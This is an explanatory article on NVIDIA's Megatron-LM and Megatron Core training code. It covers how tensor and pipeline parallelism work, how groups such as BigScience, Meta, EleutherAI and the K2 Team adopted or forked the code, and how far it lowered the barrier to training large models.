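# Megatron-LM and Megatron Core: how NVIDIA's open training code was adopted and what that changed

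## What the Megatron code does and how it became a library

Megatron-LM is open-source code from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training language models that are too large for a single chip. It runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors used for most AI training, and it trains transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. NVIDIA first published it in 2019 and has since turned the reusable parts into a library, Megatron Core, which other training programs can import. The code's adoption is relevant to disputes over how far free training software lowers the barrier to building large models and whether wide use of Megatron has tied model builders to NVIDIA's chips.

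### The memory problem

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, still a standard example among engineers, has 175 billion of them. At two bytes each they take up 350 GB, but training requires several times more memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley et al., 2019) counted what a training program has to hold in memory for every parameter when it uses Adam, one of the most popular methods for updating a model, in mixed precision. Mixed precision means the GPU does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and applies the updates in 32-bit ones.

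| What the program stores | Bytes per parameter | For 175 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradients (the direction in which to change each weight), 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Momentum (running average of the gradients), 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Variance (running average of their squares), 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
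| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

NVIDIA's A100, the leading training chip of 2021, has at most 80 GB of memory, so this state alone fills 35 A100s. Training also needs working memory, mostly for activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces and the program reuses to compute the gradients. The number of bytes per parameter also varies with the number formats. NVIDIA's documentation page *Distributed Optimizer* lists 18 bytes for Megatron with 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients, which would bring the total to 3.15 TB and the minimum to 40 GPUs.

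The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU runs a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data, and after every batch the GPUs average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This saves time but not memory. Every copy still needs the full 2.8 TB, so engineers have to split a model of this size across GPUs.

### Tensor parallelism

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, did this by splitting the matrices inside each layer. A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block relates the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text to one another; the other block, a multi-layer perceptron, multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a curved function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix B. In symbols, Y = GeLU(XA) and Z = YB. With two GPUs the split works like this:

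1. Both GPUs hold all of X. The first GPU holds the left half of A's columns, A₁, and the second holds the right half, A₂.
2. The first GPU computes Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and the second computes Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂). Each now has half the columns of Y, complete and correct, and neither has needed anything from the other.
3. The first GPU holds the top half of B's rows, B₁, and the second holds the bottom half, B₂. They compute Y₁B₁ and Y₂B₂.
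4. The GPUs add their two partial results, Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂, and each keeps the sum. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.

The column split has to come first because of GeLU. If the GPUs divided A by rows, each would hold only one part of a sum, X₁A₁ or X₂A₂, and the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. For example, GeLU(1) + GeLU(−1) is about 0.68, while GeLU(1 − 1) is 0. The GPUs would have to exchange and add their results before applying GeLU. Splitting the first matrix by columns and the second by rows avoids that exchange and leaves one per block.

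Attention is even easier to split, because it consists of independent "heads". Each GPU takes some of the heads, and the matrix that combines their outputs is split by rows, like B. A full layer then needs two all-reduces on the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions, and two on the backward pass, when it computes the gradients. Shoeybi and colleagues could add these few operations to an ordinary program in PyTorch, the common framework for neural networks, without a new compiler.

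Tensor parallelism needs very fast links because the GPUs must communicate in every layer and largely wait while they do. In the servers that Shoeybi and colleagues used, GPUs exchanged data at 300 GB per second inside a server, while the links between servers carried 100 GB per second. Rajbhandari and colleagues tried Megatron-LM on a 40-billion-parameter model spread over two servers and got about 5 trillion operations per second from each GPU, under 5% of what the chip could do. They worked at Microsoft and were presenting a competing method, but NVIDIA's own engineers found the same problem. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues reported in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that tensor parallelism alone works up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight A100s. Larger models don't fit in one server, so the traffic has to use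 the slower links.

### Pipeline parallelism and the combined method

For larger models, Narayanan and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft Research, combined tensor parallelism inside each server with pipeline parallelism across servers. In a pipeline, each group of GPUs holds a stage, which is a run of consecutive layers, and passes its output to the next stage. Data crosses between servers only at the stage boundaries. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight stages would hold 12 each. By the paper's formulas, eight-way tensor parallelism in such a stage requires each GPU to communicate 84 times the size of one layer's output for each small batch. Two neighboring stages exchange a total of twice the size of one layer's output, half going forward and half going back.

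The drawback is idle time. If the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would be working at any moment, so the program cuts the batch into m small batches and feeds them in one after another. With p stages, the last stage waits p − 1 forward steps for its first input, and the first stage waits for p − 1 backward steps at the end. If a stage needs time t for the forward and backward pass of one small batch, each stage is idle for (p − 1)t, against an ideal computing time of mt, which gives a ratio of (p − 1)/m. The pipeline has to empty after each batch because all the data in a batch must use the same version of the weights. Some earlier systems didn't empty the pipeline and accepted slightly outdated weights, but Megatron's developers chose to keep the exact mathematics of ordinary training.

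More small batches mean less idle time, but each one contains at least one sequence of text, so a large m requires a large total batch, and very large batches can slow learning. A large m also takes more memory under a simple schedule that runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, because the activations for all m small batches must be stored. Megatron instead alternates one forward and one backward pass once the pipeline is full, so it stores activations for at most p small batches at a time. Narayanan and colleagues also introduced an interleaved schedule, in which each GPU holds v separate groups of consecutive layers instead of one. This divides the idle time by v but multiplies the communication between stages by v. In their tests it raised speed by 10% or more.

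In the example, eight-way tensor parallelism and an eight-stage pipeline spread one copy of the model over 64 GPUs. Each GPU holds about 44 GB of the 2.8 TB, which leaves some 36 GB for activations and buffers. Data parallelism speeds up training by running 16 copies at once, on 1,024 GPUs. If each copy works through 64 small batches per update, the pipeline's idle time is 7/64, or about 11%, of the ideal computing time. Interleaving with v = 2 would halve that. Megatron's distributed optimizer can also save memory by dividing the optimizer state among the 16 copies instead of storing all of it in each one. The idea comes from ZeRO, a method by Rajbhandari and colleagues that is part of Microsoft's training library DeepSpeed. NVIDIA's formula for the memory needed is 6 + 12/d bytes per parameter, where d is the number of copies, so the 18-byte version of the example falls from 49 GB per GPU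 to about 18 GB.

NVIDIA itself put forward the same eight-by-eight layout in a 2021 blog post, which gave a training time for GPT-3 of just over a month on 1,024 A100s. The estimate in the paper is 34 days, from the formula 8TP/(nX), where T is the number of training tokens (300 billion), P the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs and X the measured speed of each GPU (140 trillion operations per second). A single V100, the previous-generation chip, would have needed about 288 years. The 34-day figure is a projection from short measurements and doesn't allow for hardware failures or restarts.

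Narayanan and colleagues also compared their method with ZeRO-3, the version of ZeRO that divides weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs and needs no changes to the model. For a 175-billion-parameter model on 384 GPUs, the two were close, with Megatron at 153 trillion operations per second per GPU and ZeRO-3 at 144. With the same total batch on 1,536 GPUs, Megatron reached 141 and ZeRO-3 only 44. The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to ZeRO-3 because it was run without tensor parallelism, which it can use, as Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result helps explain why groups with very large clusters wanted Megatron's approach. Megatron's users did have to choose a mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism themselves, and a poor choice could halve the speed. Narayanan and colleagues offer rules of thumb for this, not an automatic search.

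### What mixture-of-experts models require

These methods are poorly suited to many recent models. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the perceptron block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 685 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The GPUs must store training state for all 685 billion but do comparatively little arithmetic, and slicing each small expert would leave matrices too small to keep a GPU busy. The usual solution is expert parallelism, which places whole experts on different GPUs. In the process described in NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a small router network picks the experts for each token, the token is sent to the GPUs that hold them, the experts process it, and the results are sent back. Without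 optimization, this communication can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

Attention layers have no experts and still do best with tensor parallelism, so no single layout suits both them and the expert layers. Megatron Core now lets the two kinds of layer use different layouts on the same GPUs, which reduces the minimum number of GPUs needed. Splitting long texts eight ways and experts eight ways used to require 64 GPUs but now requires only eight.

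### From research code to library

NVIDIA announced the original Megatron project in 2019 with a model of 8.3 billion parameters, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2 and 5.6 times its size. According to the announcement, titled *MegatronLM*, the largest model that fits on one GPU without splitting has 1.2 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100 GPUs. It published the code on GitHub but withheld the model's weights.

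Narayanan and colleagues added their work to the same repository in 2021. Their largest test ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 502 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second), or 52% of the chips' theoretical peak. They did not finish training that model, which they estimated would take 84 days. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes how NVIDIA and Microsoft fully trained a 530-billion-parameter model with a closely related layout, which used eight-way tensor and 35-way pipeline parallelism.

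Up to this point Megatron-LM was a set of research scripts. A group that wanted its parallelism in a different training program generally had to copy the repository and modify it, as Microsoft did for Megatron-DeepSpeed. To create Megatron Core, NVIDIA extracted the parts that any training program might need, including the transformer layers, the parallelism and the optimizers, and gave them interfaces that outside code can call. NVIDIA announced the library in January 2024, although the release list of NVIDIA's *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026) goes back to version 0.1.0, dated May 11, 2023.

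The repository still holds both Megatron-LM and Megatron Core. Its front page, NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, now describes Megatron-LM as a reference example that combines Megatron Core with ready-made training scripts, for research teams and people learning the methods. Megatron Core is for engineers building their own training systems. NVIDIA's *Overview* of the software lists the company's own NeMo Framework and its reinforcement-learning toolkit, NeMo RL, among the programs that run on the library.

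In October 2025 NVIDIA added Megatron Bridge, which converts saved models between Megatron's format and that of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A developer can use it to load a published model into Megatron, train it further and publish the result. In December 2025 NVIDIA moved all development and automated testing of Megatron Core to GitHub and invited outside contributions. Before that, outsiders could read and copy the code but saw less of how it was developed.

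### Speed, current release and license

The headline benchmark on the repository's front page is a run of a 462-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100 GPUs, the successor to the A100. NVIDIA reports that the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic spent on the model's own computations rises with model size, from 41% for the smallest model to as much as 47%, because larger matrices use more of a GPU's capacity. For a model of about 175 billion parameters, the share falls from 47% on 96 GPUs to 42% on 4,608, as communication takes up more of each step. A table on NVIDIA's product page lists somewhat different runs, with 50% for a 314-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs and 43% for a 509-billion-parameter model on 3,840.

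NVIDIA did not train these models to convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement. The timings cover everything in a training step, including data loading and logging, so they are good evidence of speed, but not of whether a run of that size would stay stable for months or produce a good model. The 52% figure from 2021 counts a second forward pass that the program runs to save memory, which is about a quarter of all the arithmetic. The newer measure, as usually defined, excludes such repeated work. On that basis the 2021 result would be about 39%, so the newer figure of 47% does not mean that the code has become less efficient.

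NVIDIA released the current version of Megatron Core, 0.20.1, on November 19, 2026, the latest release in a year that had five numbered series, from 0.16 to 0.20. The package carries a BSD license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, commercially or not, as long as the copyright notices stay in place. A 2020 copy of the license file at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, has BSD-style terms for NVIDIA's own files and the similarly permissive Apache and MIT licenses for code that NVIDIA took from Hugging Face, Google and Facebook.

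## Who has used and forked the code

Developers outside NVIDIA have forked the whole Megatron-LM repository, imported Megatron Core as a library, or copied a single module or method. These approaches make them dependent on NVIDIA to very different degrees.

### Kinds of adoption

A fork is a copy of a repository that others develop separately. A group that trains a model on a fork of Megatron-LM started from NVIDIA's code, but it need not depend on NVIDIA afterwards, because the fork keeps working whatever the company does next. But the fork's engineers have to merge NVIDIA's later improvements by hand, which gets harder as the two versions diverge.

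A training program that imports Megatron Core is tied more closely to NVIDIA. Its developers get new features by installing a newer version, but they also have to follow NVIDIA's decisions about the library. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced that version 0.17.0 would drop support for Python 3.10 and told developers who use the library to require at least Python 3.12 in their programs. Developers who object can stay on an old version or fork the library, though leaving takes work.

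Copying one module, such as the data loader, puts some NVIDIA code into a program that may otherwise have little to do with Megatron. Using only a method requires no NVIDIA code, since a capable team can implement tensor parallelism from the description Shoeybi and colleagues published. Citations of their paper are poor evidence that a project depends on NVIDIA's code, because some authors cite it for the software and others only for the idea.

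### From NVIDIA's repository to BLOOM

The best publicly documented series of forks runs from NVIDIA to Microsoft to BigScience, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face and language researchers in France started. Microsoft forked Megatron-LM and combined it with its own DeepSpeed library to make Megatron-DeepSpeed. BigScience forked Megatron-DeepSpeed, added to it, and used the result to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

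Before that, NVIDIA and Microsoft had combined Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed to train the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. They took tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM and pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed. They trained the model on 270 billion tokens on NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, where a single copy of the model occupied 280 A100s. This was a strong demonstration of the software, but its own developers were running it, so BLOOM is better evidence of what outsiders could do.

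Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* and the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2024), specify which parts came from which company.

| Component | Came from | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer implementation | Megatron-LM | Defines the layers of the model |
| Tensor parallelism | Megatron-LM | Splits the matrices inside each layer |
| Fused kernels | Megatron-LM | Combine several small GPU operations into one |
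| Data loader | Megatron-LM | Cuts the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and shuffles them |
| ZeRO, stage 1 | DeepSpeed | Divides the optimizer state among the copies of the model |
| Pipeline parallelism | DeepSpeed | Places groups of layers on different GPUs |
| BF16 optimizer | DeepSpeed | Updates the weights in 32-bit numbers while the model computes in a 16-bit format, BF16 |

A GPU normally runs a small program, called a kernel, for each operation. It writes each kernel's result to memory and reads it back for the next, which for simple operations takes longer than the arithmetic. A fused kernel does several operations before writing a result to memory. One of Megatron-LM's fused kernels adds a bias term and applies GeLU in a single pass, which takes roughly half as long as doing them separately. Narayanan and colleagues found that fusion raised the training speed of a 175-billion-parameter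 model by 19%. These kernels use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and run only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

Megatron-LM had its own pipeline and its own BF16 optimizer, but BigScience chose DeepSpeed's versions because they worked with ZeRO. BLOOM's training code therefore descends from NVIDIA's repository, but about half of the software that spread the training over many GPUs was Microsoft's. BigScience's engineers also tested ZeRO-3, which needs no tensor parallelism, and found Megatron-DeepSpeed faster on their cluster. By the time they finished, ZeRO-3 had improved so much that, according to Hugging Face, they might have chosen it instead.

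BigScience trained BLOOM from March to July 2022 on Jean Zay, a publicly funded French supercomputer, using 384 A100s in 48 servers. The run took about 3.5 months and 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The fastest configuration reached 156 trillion operations per second on each GPU, half the chip's theoretical peak and about the speed NVIDIA's engineers had reported for a model of this size. Hugging Face puts the training data at 350 billion tokens, while *BLOOM* gives a more detailed count of 366 billion. The team made one pass through a collection of 341 billion tokens, then added 25 billion repeated tokens because new research suggested that large models needed more data.

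### The work that remained

Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training. Before BLOOM, they had spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model that failed. They trained it on V100s in FP16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value is about 65,500, so even 300 × 300 exceeds it. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, kept jumping to levels the model could not recover from. Restarting from an earlier saved copy usually only delayed the failure.

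BF16, which the A100 supports, also uses 16 bits but covers the same range as 32-bit numbers, with less precision. Olatunji Ruwase, one of DeepSpeed's developers, wrote the BF16 optimizer shortly before the BLOOM run, and the team debugged it under pressure because its time on the supercomputer was limited. The loss jumped suddenly only once during the run, and the model quickly recovered. BigScience had also changed chips and kept an extra normalization layer that had steadied the 104-billion-parameter model, so the comparison doesn't show that BF16 alone made training more stable. But the developers of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed also advised against FP16 after training their 530-billion-parameter model.

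Other problems came from the size of the run and of the vocabulary:

- The program hung on 48 servers until the engineers made the GPUs' operations run one at a time and split the parameters into smaller groups. Neither problem had appeared in smaller tests.
- BLOOM's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens made its embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, larger than an ordinary layer (7.2 GB against 4.9 GB). The engineers had to count it as a layer of its own when dividing the model into stages. Otherwise the first and last stages would have filled their memory while most of the other GPUs had plenty to spare.
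- One or two GPUs failed every week. The team saved the model every three hours and kept four spare servers ready, so a crash cost about an hour and a half of training on average.

BigScience also had direct help from the people who wrote the software, which few groups that download the code could count on. Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and NVIDIA's Megatron team answered numerous questions. Hugging Face names six people outside the company as the project's engineering foundation. They include Deepak Narayanan, lead author on the paper about Megatron's combined parallelism, and Samyam Rajbhandari, lead author on the ZeRO paper.

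The available software also influenced the model's design. According to *BLOOM*, BigScience did not consider a mixture-of-experts model because no widely used GPU code was suitable for training one at scale.

### Forks and library users in 2025 and 2026

Megatron Core has since filled that gap. NVIDIA used it to train its own Nemotron 3 family, mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba layers, which process long texts with less computation. NVIDIA also says that it is widely used in universities and industry to train mixture-of-experts models of up to trillions of parameters on clusters of up to thousands of GPUs, but this is a general claim by the supplier. NVIDIA ran its benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 itself to show that the library can handle the two designs, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba adopted it. Technical reports from outside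 developers are more reliable evidence of adoption.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented recent run on a fork, which trained Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich forked Megatron-LM mainly to change the model's design, including adding a new activation function called xIELU, which plays the role that GeLU plays in older models. The run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips.

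Besides Megatron-LM's parallelism, the Swiss group used its file format to store 63 TB of training text, and ran the program inside software packages from NVIDIA. It used four-way tensor parallelism because each server on the Alps supercomputer has four GPUs rather than eight. With some versions of the software, xIELU stopped the program from starting, so engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre wrote a custom CUDA kernel. One of the authors works for NVIDIA and three work for HPE, which built the supercomputer, so the suppliers' own engineers took part here too.

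In Japan, the LLM-jp group trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with Megatron-LM. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-jp-4* that the group trained each model on about 12 trillion tokens, using H200s, a more recent NVIDIA chip, on the ABCI cluster. The group chose the parallel layout by timing every feasible combination on the servers it had, so the search that Narayanan and colleagues left to users in 2021 was still partly manual. It also kept its models close to the Llama 2 and Qwen3 designs, partly because existing tools, including Megatron-LM, already supported them. Developers can therefore depend on common software when they design a model as well as when they run the code, because a developer who wants others to be able to retrain the model has a reason to avoid designs that the software can't handle.

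The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built its pretraining system on Megatron Core. *K2-V2* (2025) presents the resulting model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Each batch had 1,200 sequences, and each copy of the model processed three of them on eight GPUs, which implies about 3,200 H200s in total. The team used tensor parallelism but not pipeline parallelism, because with so few sequences per copy the pipeline stages would have been idle much of the time. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), PyTorch's counterpart to ZeRO-3, might have been another way to save memory, but Megatron Core did not fully support it when the team set up its system.

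Other developers use Megatron Core indirectly, through Megatron Bridge. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from scores on them. Usually one program generates the answers and another trains the model. After each update, the training program has to send the new weights to the generating program, often in a different format. Megatron Bridge converts the weights, and NVIDIA has connected it to several popular reinforcement-learning frameworks.

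*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how its developers used Megatron Bridge to continue pretraining an existing model and to fine-tune it, and NVIDIA's NeMo RL for reinforcement learning. The stages that led to the released model took about 53,000 H200 GPU-hours in total, less than 1% of the Apertus figure, although this excludes tests, failed runs and the training of the original model. The developers used NVIDIA's software at every stage of training without having to fork or modify the repository.

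### Stars and forks on GitHub

In May 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 8,839 stars and 1,985 forks for the Megatron-LM repository. On November 7, 2026, Star History's *NVIDIA/Megatron-LM* page listed 18,300 stars and 4,700 forks. Interest has clearly grown, but stars and forks are not a good measure of how much the code is used for training.

Stars and forks are weak evidence of use, because a star is only a bookmark and making a fork takes one click. For example, Ecosyste.ms lists a personal copy of the fork made by BigCode, an open project for code-writing models. The copy has no stars, and its owner had not changed it for over two years, yet it counts the same as the Apertus fork, which ran on thousands of GPUs for months. The most important uses may not be counted at all. A company can download the repository and develop it privately, and a program that installs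 Megatron Core from Python's public package index doesn't need a fork. NVIDIA's move from research scripts to a library may therefore have made forks a less useful measure.

### Is every serious open codebase a derivative?

In June 2026 Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher known for his work on the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, asked whether any serious open pretraining codebase was not derived from Megatron-LM. The question is reasonable because many projects have forked or imported the code, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library, which builds on Megatron and DeepSpeed. Possible counterexamples are TorchTitan, from PyTorch's developers, and Olmo-core, from the Allen Institute for AI.

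The K2 Team, which had used Megatron Core in 2025, later trained six new models on its own open-source framework, xLLM, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. xLLM combines PyTorch's FSDP with an eight-way split of layers and experts inside each server, and it has no pipeline parallelism. Developers can change the data, model designs and training stages without rebuilding the rest of the system.

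Whether xLLM answers Beyer's question depends on what counts as a derivative. *K2-Horizon* credits Shoeybi and colleagues with tensor parallelism, so xLLM does draw on ideas from Megatron-LM. But if that is enough to make it a derivative, so is almost any program that splits matrices across GPUs, and the question would reveal little about reliance on NVIDIA's software. If a derivative has to be a fork or an import, xLLM is a good counterexample. The K2 Team pretrained its 70-billion-parameter model with Megatron Core and used xLLM for the later training stages. Within a year the team had extended xLLM to pretraining, so for this team at least, building on NVIDIA's library did not prevent a later move to its own code.

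## How far the code lowered the barrier to training large models

Training a large model takes money for computing and skilled people, and free code can reduce the need for both. The most detailed evidence on how much Megatron helped dates from 2019 to 2022, when other developers were trying to match OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Two researchers questioned the people involved at the time.

### The case for a large effect

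In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a 2022 Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews, Toby Shevlane concluded that the Megatron release made it very easy for anyone with enough GPUs to train models like GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 as a graduate student at Brown University, told Shevlane that even a high school student could now replicate it, given NVIDIA's code and enough money. Before NVIDIA published the code, he said, training such a model on GPUs meant writing a lot more code than training it on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

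Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier found that Megatron-LM code was used to develop BLOOM, Meta's OPT-175B, Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, an independent research collective. He inferred that the code significantly reduced the talent needed to start a project to train such a model. Meta and AI21 used the code even though they could afford good engineers, so the benefit was not limited to small groups.

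Meta's use of the code is good evidence for this view. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's own training program, metaseq, which took its tensor parallelism and initial weight settings from Megatron-LM. When the run became unstable, the team tried various changes, including a newer version of Megatron, which made training faster and slowed the growth of the activations, a warning sign of instability. Meta, one of the richest AI companies, was therefore getting useful improvements from NVIDIA's engineers during its largest run.

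Efficient code also saves compute. NVIDIA measured a threefold difference in speed against ZeRO-3 on its larger cluster. A difference that large can determine whether a group with a fixed number of GPU-hours can train a given model.

### The case that compute and expertise set the limit

Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and expertise as the next. He ranked open-source tools third among the things that made development easier or more likely, after publicity about GPT-3's abilities and donated compute. He estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with a 90% interval of 64% to 98%. On that estimate, even code that halved salaries would have cut the total by only 6 or 7%. These figures are rough, since Cottier also estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as labor, which would make its share 94%.

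These figures also understate how scarce skill was, as Cottier acknowledged. His estimate of labor costs, about $1.7 million for an average project, includes salaries but not benefits or the cost of recruiting people with the right experience. A project can fail because it lacks an engineer whose salary would have been a tiny part of the budget. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of billions of parameters.

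Money can partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3, because they would have needed cheap hardware, used it efficiently, and gotten almost everything right the first time. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, since they could afford failed attempts and slower training. These estimates come from a simple model, but they suggest that good free code helps teams with tight budgets most.

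Cottier's survey of models up to September 2022 supports the view that money was a bigger barrier than software. He counted a model as similar to GPT-3 if it was a dense language model trained with at least 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million, or from such a company together with a university or state body. If software had been the main barrier, universities or independent groups might have trained such a model on their own after NVIDIA published the full combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism in April 2021. However, the survey period ended 17 months later, which is not long for a group that first has to find the hardware.

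Well-funded labs could also train large models without Megatron. Google and its sister company DeepMind trained models larger than GPT-3 with Google's own software. Megatron's wide adoption elsewhere shows that it was useful and free, but not how much longer its users would have taken to train large models without it.

### The GPT-2 replications

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, because it was worried about misuse. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours trying to reproduce it. He had never worked with a transformer or a TPU. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need" and that the main bottleneck was compute, not technical difficulty. Google gave him free use of TPUs, which he estimated was worth around $43,000.

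Leahy still had trouble with the software, and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he complained bitterly about Google's documentation and error messages. His model was also much weaker than GPT-2. He explained in *Addendum* that he hadn't known all the details of OpenAI's method and had made beginner's mistakes in his evaluation, such as letting training and test data mix. His project shows that a novice could train a model of this size, but not that a novice could match a leading lab.

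*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, came closer in August 2019. Their model scored slightly below the largest GPT-2 on most tests of text prediction and above the second largest. They used about $500,000 worth of free Google compute. Gokaslan said most of it was wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought someone willing to wait over a month could train such a model for less than $10,000.

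Neither project used Megatron. Both ran on TPUs, and Leahy announced his before NVIDIA had published anything about Megatron. A student with donated compute could therefore train a model the size of GPT-2 without NVIDIA's code. Megatron added a similarly easy way to do it on GPUs.

Gokaslan's remark about the high school student also concerns GPT-2, a fairly easy case. Leahy told Shevlane that GPT-2 generally still fit on a single GPU, while GPT-3 had to be split across many machines. Cottier applied the remark to GPT-3 "by the same logic", arguing that Megatron had improved since 2019. But later projects found that splitting the model is only part of the work at that size.

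The barrier to training small models has since almost disappeared, though not because of Megatron. Willison (2024) describes llm.c, a program of about 4,000 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes on eight A100s for $20. At the same price per operation, training a model of GPT-3's size on the same amount of data as GPT-3 would cost about $850,000, even if splitting the work across hundreds of GPUs caused no loss of speed.

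### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI wanted to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a model about a ninth of its size. Leahy, by then one of the group's leading members, told Shevlane that he had only had to "plug the parts together" for GPT-2 but could not have solved GPT-3's engineering problems alone. He said those problems were manageable with DeepSpeed and five to ten good engineers.

Compute was harder to get. Google's free program could not provide enough TPUs, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered free GPUs in return for help testing them. In April 2021 Leahy said the project was waiting for hundreds of GPUs that CoreWeave had ordered, but the global chip shortage had delayed them.

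Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100s with code built on Megatron and DeepSpeed. Each GPU reached 117 trillion operations per second, about 38% of its theoretical peak. By the formula NVIDIA's engineers used for their 34-day estimate, the same GPUs at the same speed would have needed about 14 months to train a model of GPT-3's size on 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI therefore had too few GPUs for a full replication of GPT-3, even though the code could handle one.

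Sid Black, the model's main developer, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. But he also called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have both. He estimated a 40 to 50% chance that his team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only compute. Cottier thought this was probably too high, because the team had never faced the problems of a training run that large.

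Despite its lack of funding, the team was also experienced, having already trained several models of one to six billion parameters. Even so, Black and colleagues lacked the resources to search for the best training settings and estimated some of them from the values OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They also found a mistake in their code when it was too late to restart, although smaller tests suggested it did no harm. They concluded that the engineering and capital required still put large models out of reach for many small labs and independent researchers.

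### OPT-175B and GPT-3

Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful replication of GPT-3 to be made public, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Its results were close to GPT-3's on most tests, and Cottier estimates that it was cheaper.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
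| Compute cost including tests and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |

Meta's final training run for OPT was about seven times cheaper than OpenAI's for GPT-3, but better hardware, rather than Megatron, could explain most of the saving. OpenAI used V100s, while Meta used A100s, which cost about the same to rent in 2022 and could be up to six times as efficient. Zhang and colleagues attribute OPT's smaller carbon footprint, a seventh of GPT-3's, to both their software and newer NVIDIA hardware.

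Meta's team also had less to find out, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and many of its training settings, and had shown that a model of that size would work. Zhang and colleagues largely copied the design and settings to reduce the risk of instability. This alone could account for a smaller team and fewer failed experiments. But the count of 11 people leaves out the NVIDIA engineers who wrote the code that Meta reused. Some of the difference in team size may therefore be due to Megatron, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

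The code did little to handle hardware failures. Meta's 992 GPUs each ran at up to 147 trillion operations per second, and at that speed, by NVIDIA's formula, they would have processed 300 billion tokens in about 33 days. But over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 servers out of use. For each manual restart, the team ran tests to find the faulty machines and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. When the training loss diverged, the engineers also had to choose an earlier copy to restart from and lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

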